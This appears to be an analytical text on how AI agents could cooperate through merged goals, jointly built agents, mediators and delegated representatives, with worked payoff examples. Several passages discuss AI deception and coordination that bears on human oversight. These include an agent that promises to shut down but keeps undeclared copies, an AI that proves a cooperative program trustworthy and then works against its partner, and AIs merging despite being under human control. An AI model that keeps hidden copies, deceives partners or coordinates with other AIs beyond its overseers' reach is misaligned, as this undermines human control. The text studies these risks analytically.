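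Alternatively, A could adopt a single goal that never changes but counts B's payoff only until a certain date. A wouldn't resist the end date, because its goal already includes it, but it also wouldn't care about any harm to B after that date. Suppose that just before the date, A could set a trap that would later raise its own payoff by 4 and lower B's by 6. An agent with a weight of 0.7 and an ordinary timer would refuse, since it counts B's loss as 4.2. An agent with the built-in end date would set the trap (own calculation). B therefore needs to know which of these arrangements A has, as well as the date.

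## Joint agents that hold merged goals for selfish owners

Two selfish agents can get much of the benefit of a shared goal without adopting it themselves if they let a joint agent pursue it for them. Each then has to check the joint agent's goal, but not its partner's. But the two agents are still selfish, so they may want to give the joint agent less than they promised or take back what they gave.

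### Building an agent under joint watch

Tim Freeman and Wei Dai proposed joint construction on a mailing list about AI in the 2000s. Later discussions describe it in four steps:

1. The two agents bargain over the design of a new AI.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer their resources to it.
4. They shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goal.

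According to Dai, each agent needs to verify the new AI only while they are building it, which seems much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai thought that any society of AIs might therefore merge into one. AIs that can modify themselves could instead all adopt the combined goal and have a trusted third party check them. But once only two groups were left, no third party would remain.

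Gradual transfer limits what an agent can lose if its partner backs out. Suppose A and B each hold 10 units of computing time, and a unit is worth 1 to an owner that keeps it. The joint agent gets 1.5 of value from each unit and divides it equally, so each owner gets 0.75 per unit. If both hand over everything, each ends up with 15 instead of 10. They could program the joint agent to return every unit if either stops early. An agent that stops then gets 10 rather than 15, and the agent that goes first risks nothing (own calculation).

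A harsher rule would make the joint agent work only for the victim. If B stopped after each agent had handed over three units, B would keep 7 and A would get 16. That is more than the 15 A would get from completing the merger, so A would have a reason to block B's transfers and blame B (own calculation). Returning the units avoids this problem. Returning doesn't work for information, which Dai's mergers also transfer, because an agent can't give back a secret its partner has learned.

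Sceptics in these discussions pointed out that an agent could promise to shut down and then stay on, and that cheating usually takes an unexpected form. An agent might also exaggerate its strength during the bargaining to win a larger weight in the combined goal. An agent that has handed over everything can do little harm by staying on, so the danger comes from copies and resources that it never declared.

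If both owners do shut down, no selfish party remains, and the result is full replacement. The joint agent also has an advantage over two separate agents with a shared goal, because it makes both moves itself. Two agents using an old data format may each wait for the other to switch, but a joint agent can make both switches at once.

### Choosing the goal by lottery

A weighted sum of the owners' payoffs is the obvious goal for a joint agent, but some divisions the owners might agree on can't be produced by any fixed weight. On the shared server, equal weights give the owners 6 each, while a weight above 0.6 on A's payoff gives A 10 and B nothing. If A has the stronger bargaining position, the owners might settle on 7 for A and 4.5 for B. They can get this division on average with a lottery that uses a weight above 0.6 with probability 1/4 and equal weights otherwise (own calculation).

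A lottery can also make mergers possible that would otherwise fail. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it reaches its target and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but both can fail, for example by fighting a destructive war.

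A joint agent that maximised the sum of two AIs' utilities would pursue whichever target it was more likely to reach, even if the difference was tiny. If the AIs knew the odds in advance, the one with the less likely target would refuse to merge. Both might accept an even chance of either target, but a standard utility maximiser never values a lottery above the best of its possible outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an AI that is irrational by the usual definition.

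Others replied that the AIs could flip a trusted coin first and then build an agent with whichever goal wins. More generally, they could bargain over a probability distribution of weights and draw the actual weights from it. The joint agent would then be an ordinary utility maximiser.

Suppose the merged agent could reach the paperclip target with probability 80% and the staple target with probability 78%, while a war would give each AI a 30% chance. If the target is chosen by a fair coin flip, the AIs' chances are 40% and 39%, so both prefer merging to war. They would also accept a biased coin, as long as it picks staples between about 38.5% and 62.5% of the time (own calculation). Its odds can therefore reflect what each AI would expect from a war.

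The coin flip solves this problem as long as the loser can't back out. Both AIs want the deal before the flip, but afterwards the loser has no reason to want the joint agent to succeed, so the AIs should hand over their resources before they flip.

In Dai's second, harder example, two AIs find a safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Acting separately, each expects 2.7 from trying its guess, so both try. A joint agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, which makes a try worth only 1.35. It would try neither, so the AIs would refuse to build it. Drawing lots over whose payoff counts for more doesn't help if the joint agent still averages their beliefs, because the AIs disagree about the facts.

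### When owners make different predictions

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows how a joint agent should handle such disagreements. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

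If the robot splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 27, because Alice is 90% sure it will see red and Bob is 90% sure it will see green. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which is a bet on the color. Critch and Russell (2017) point out in *Servant of Many Masters* that people can bet on a celebrity's birth year even if nothing else depends on the answer.

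No robot with fixed weights would carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person. Critch proves that an efficient joint agent has to follow two rules instead:

- It judges how well a plan serves each owner by that owner's own beliefs.
- It multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability which that owner had given to what the agent has since observed.

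If the weights start equal, a red cake moves them to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, so Alice gets the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights would move to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake, which both would want because the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them (own calculation). If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, which gives the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi derived for that case.

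Critch's first rule also solves the safe problem. If the contents go to the AI whose combination opens the safe, the joint agent values each try at 2.7 according to the relevant owner's beliefs, so it tries both combinations, as the separate AIs would have (own calculation).

An efficient plan in this sense can still lower the total the owners receive. Splitting the cake produces a total of 40, while giving it to one person produces only 30 (own calculation). Alice and Bob both expect to gain from the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the odds. Owners who care about the total should try to settle the disagreement before they build the robot. Critch assumes that the owners already know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and suggests that they could also trade information for weight.

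Owners may also lie about their beliefs, a problem Critch leaves open. Suppose Alice is 60% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green. If Alice is honest and the weights start equal, the robot gives her the whole cake on red and gives Bob the whole cake on green, so she expects 18. If she claims to be 50% sure, she still gets the whole cake on red, but the robot splits it on green. By her true beliefs she now expects 26, while Bob's expectation falls from 27 to 18 (own calculation).

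In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested a joint agent in a small grid world. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would slip. In a world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Those eight moves had cut the second owner's weight relative to the first's to about a sixth of its starting value (own calculation). In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

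The experiment also tracked how much reward the losing owner expected as the agent moved. In the world without slips, the second owner still expected a reward until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. Desai and colleagues warn that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

This temptation can erase the gain from the bet. Suppose that whoever loses the cake can force an even split with probability q. Alice and Bob then each expect 27 − 7q. If the loser can always force a split, each expects 20, no more than they would get by splitting the cake from the start (own calculation).

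### Mediators

A joint agent doesn't need a merged goal if it follows a simple rule. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, study mediators, which are reliable systems that play only for agents that choose to use them. On the shared server, a mediator could cooperate for both owners if both delegate to it, and defect for an owner that delegates alone. The table gives A's payoff first (own calculation).

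| | B delegates | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 6, 6 | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |
| A cooperates directly | 0, 10 | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A defects directly | 2, 2 | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does at least as well by delegating as by acting for itself, whatever B does. If B delegates too, A gets 6 instead of the 2 it would get by defecting. Both owners remain selfish, and neither needs to know anything about the other's goal. They only have to trust the mediator and make sure that an owner who delegates can't also act for itself.

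Joint construction can work in much the same way if a trusted service builds a program that cooperates only when both agents have submitted it and handed over their moves.

In larger groups, several members might leave the mediator together. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore look for arrangements in which no group of agents can change its actions so that all its members gain. They show that mediators can make many desirable outcomes stable in this sense.

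A mediator can also compute a good outcome itself. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), each agent submits an action and chooses whether to delegate. The mediator then finds the actions that give the delegating agents the highest total payoff without leaving any of them worse off than under the submitted actions. If A and B both delegate and submit "defect", their submitted actions would give them 2 each, and the mediator raises this to 6 each. If A submits "cooperate" instead, the submitted actions would give A 0 and B 10. No other outcome gives B at least 10, so A gets 0 (own calculation). Selfish owners should therefore submit the action they would take without a mediator.

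On the server, it is easy to predict what would happen without a deal, since a selfish agent always defects. In the game of Chicken, each agent may expect the other to give way. The owners then disagree about what would happen without a deal, and so about which deals would be an improvement.

### Representatives with their own goals

Owners who can't agree on a joint agent can each appoint a separate representative and give it a goal that differs from their own. Economists call this strategic delegation. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied firms whose owners want profit but reward their managers partly for sales.

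The two firms from the earlier examples earn a profit per unit of 12 minus their total output. Without delegation, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If A's owner visibly promises a manager a bonus of 3 per unit sold, the manager makes 6 units and B cuts back to 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9, ignoring the managers' pay. But B's owner can do the same. If both owners choose their bonuses freely, each offers 2.4 per unit, and each firm makes 4.8 units and earns only 11.52 (own calculation).

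Both owners end up worse off because each chose a goal for its manager to gain an advantage over the other. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd found that owners instead discourage their managers from pursuing sales, which keeps prices higher. Selfish owners who choose goals separately therefore face the same problem as agents that choose their own goals separately, and their results depend on the game.

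### Improvements that need no prediction

Owners can do better if they change their representatives' goals together. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that leave no owner worse off, no matter how the representatives would have played the original game.

In one example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. Each commission can also raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, so both commissions raise armies, and if both claim the desert, the countries go to war.

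The countries can instead tell their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat two unarmed claims as if they were as bad as war. The commissions face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same decisions about whether to claim the desert, but if both claim it, there is no war. Neither country has to predict what its commission will do. Each country must make its instructions conditional on the other country doing the same, because a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion.

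The commissions' new goals don't make them care more about the other country. Each commission avoids a double claim as carefully as it used to avoid war, even though its own country would hardly mind one. If the commissions knew and cared that a double claim was harmless, they would make claims more freely and the scheme would fail.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. In some games, changing one representative is enough. For instance, if one player commits its robot not to steal a shared resource, the other player's robot no longer has to guard it.

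Later work uses payments as well as instructions. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which players A and B each dare or swerve. B has a third option, to concede, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B nothing. B would never choose it, because swerving is always better for B. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and what they write determines their actual moves.

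| What A and B choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "dare" and B writes "swerve", for example, B really concedes and A pays B 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve (own calculation). Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives to dare or swerve are unchanged. Neither is ever worse off, and they don't need to agree on how the original game would have gone. But the agreement can't remove the crash entirely, because both would always dare if daring were safe.

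An outside bettor can help when the players have no option like conceding. Without that option, every outcome of this Chicken game gives the players a total of 6, except a crash, which gives them −18. The players can agree never to crash and to pay a bettor a total of 24 if both write "dare". Their payoffs are then the same as in a crash, so they have the same reason to avoid both writing "dare". They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the price. If the bettor expects each to write "dare" one time in six, the right is worth 2/3, and the players' expected total rises from 5 1/3 to 6.

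The scheme relies on the players honouring a very unwelcome promise. After two "dares", they could both swerve and get 3 each, but each would then have to give up 12, leaving each with −9 (own calculation), so a selfish player would want to refuse. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies promises that others can check only after the event. Such promises would need a penalty large enough to deter refusal.

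Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, to see how often such improvements exist. Agreements that combined written choices with payments worked in many more games than earlier methods and brought larger gains. But payments also made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other. Changing only the representatives' goals tended to leave the players less to disagree about.

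*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) extends the idea to agents that do form expectations about each other. Each agent's program first works out what it would do by default. If those choices would clash and both programs allow renegotiation, they switch to an outcome that is better for both agents.

A safe improvement reduces the damage from a clash, but it doesn't prevent agents from making incompatible demands. For example, two AIs might each build a representative that insists on 60% of a resource, before either can see what the other has built. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that readable code helps agents cooperate but can also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

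### Underfunding the joint agent

Selfish owners may all want a joint agent to exist and still leave it without resources. In the computing-time example, each unit A hands over brings A only 0.75, so A prefers to keep it. The table shows the payoffs if each owner gives all 10 units or none (own calculation).

| | B gives 10 | B gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A gives 10 | 15, 15 | 7.5, 17.5 |
| A gives nothing | 17.5, 7.5 | 10, 10 |

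This is another prisoner's dilemma. Even a joint agent with a perfectly merged goal achieves nothing if neither owner funds it. More owners make the problem worse. If three owners share the 1.5 equally, each unit returns only 0.5 to the owner that gave it.

Modest partial blending would solve the problem. When A gives a unit, A loses 0.25 and B gains 0.75, so A gives if it puts a weight of at least 1/3 on B's payoff. The required weight rises to 1/2 with three owners and approaches 2/3 in very large groups (own calculation). Two owners could therefore fund a joint agent while caring about each other only half as much as they would need to to cooperate on the server without it.

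Owners that stay entirely selfish need a rule for funding the joint agent. The joint agent could accept a unit from one owner only if the other matches it. Each owner then gets 1.5 back for every 1 it gives, so both give everything. If the joint agent can direct its benefits, it could also divide them according to what each owner gave. With a plain equal-weight goal, it would have no reason to do this once it had the resources, since the total would be the same under any division, so the owners have to write the rule into its design.

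### Taking back control and competing from outside

An owner may fund the joint agent and then change its mind. If A can withdraw its 10 units while B's stay in, A gets 17.5, the same as if it had never contributed. The owners can remove this temptation by agreeing that any withdrawal returns both owners' units. A would then get only 10 by withdrawing, compared with 15 by leaving its units in.

An owner might also try to seize the whole joint agent. If success would bring A all 30 units of value and failure would leave it with nothing, A tries when its chance of success is above 1/2 (own calculation). An owner that has handed over all its resources will rarely have such a chance, but one that kept a private army of copies might. This is why the owners in Freeman and Dai's proposal shut down at the end.

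Even a flawless joint agent doesn't show how its owner will behave. *Proof of Collusion* describes an AI that builds a cooperative program, proves to its partner that the program is trustworthy, and then acts against the partner by other means. To rule this out, the AI would have to prove that it and the program are the same agent, perhaps with secure hardware and audits of chip factories. Otherwise, the joint agent secures cooperation only in the dealings it controls. If the owners let it handle 70% of their encounters on the server and defect in the rest, they capture 70% of the gains (own calculation).

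A stake in the joint agent gives its owners some reason not to raid it. If A receives half of what the joint agent produces, A also bears half of any damage A does to it. A wouldn't carry out a raid that gained A 2 and cost the joint agent 6, because A's share of the loss would be 3. If the same raid gained A 4, A would carry it out, even though the total would fall by 2 (own calculation). Under full replacement, A would refuse both raids.

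Some AIs can't promise to leave a joint agent alone, because people can shut down or change both the AI and any successor it helps build. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that this could prevent a merger even between two AIs under human control, unless both were controllable in the same way. One possible remedy would let either side's overseers stop the joint agent but not redirect it, and would return each owner's resources if they stop it.
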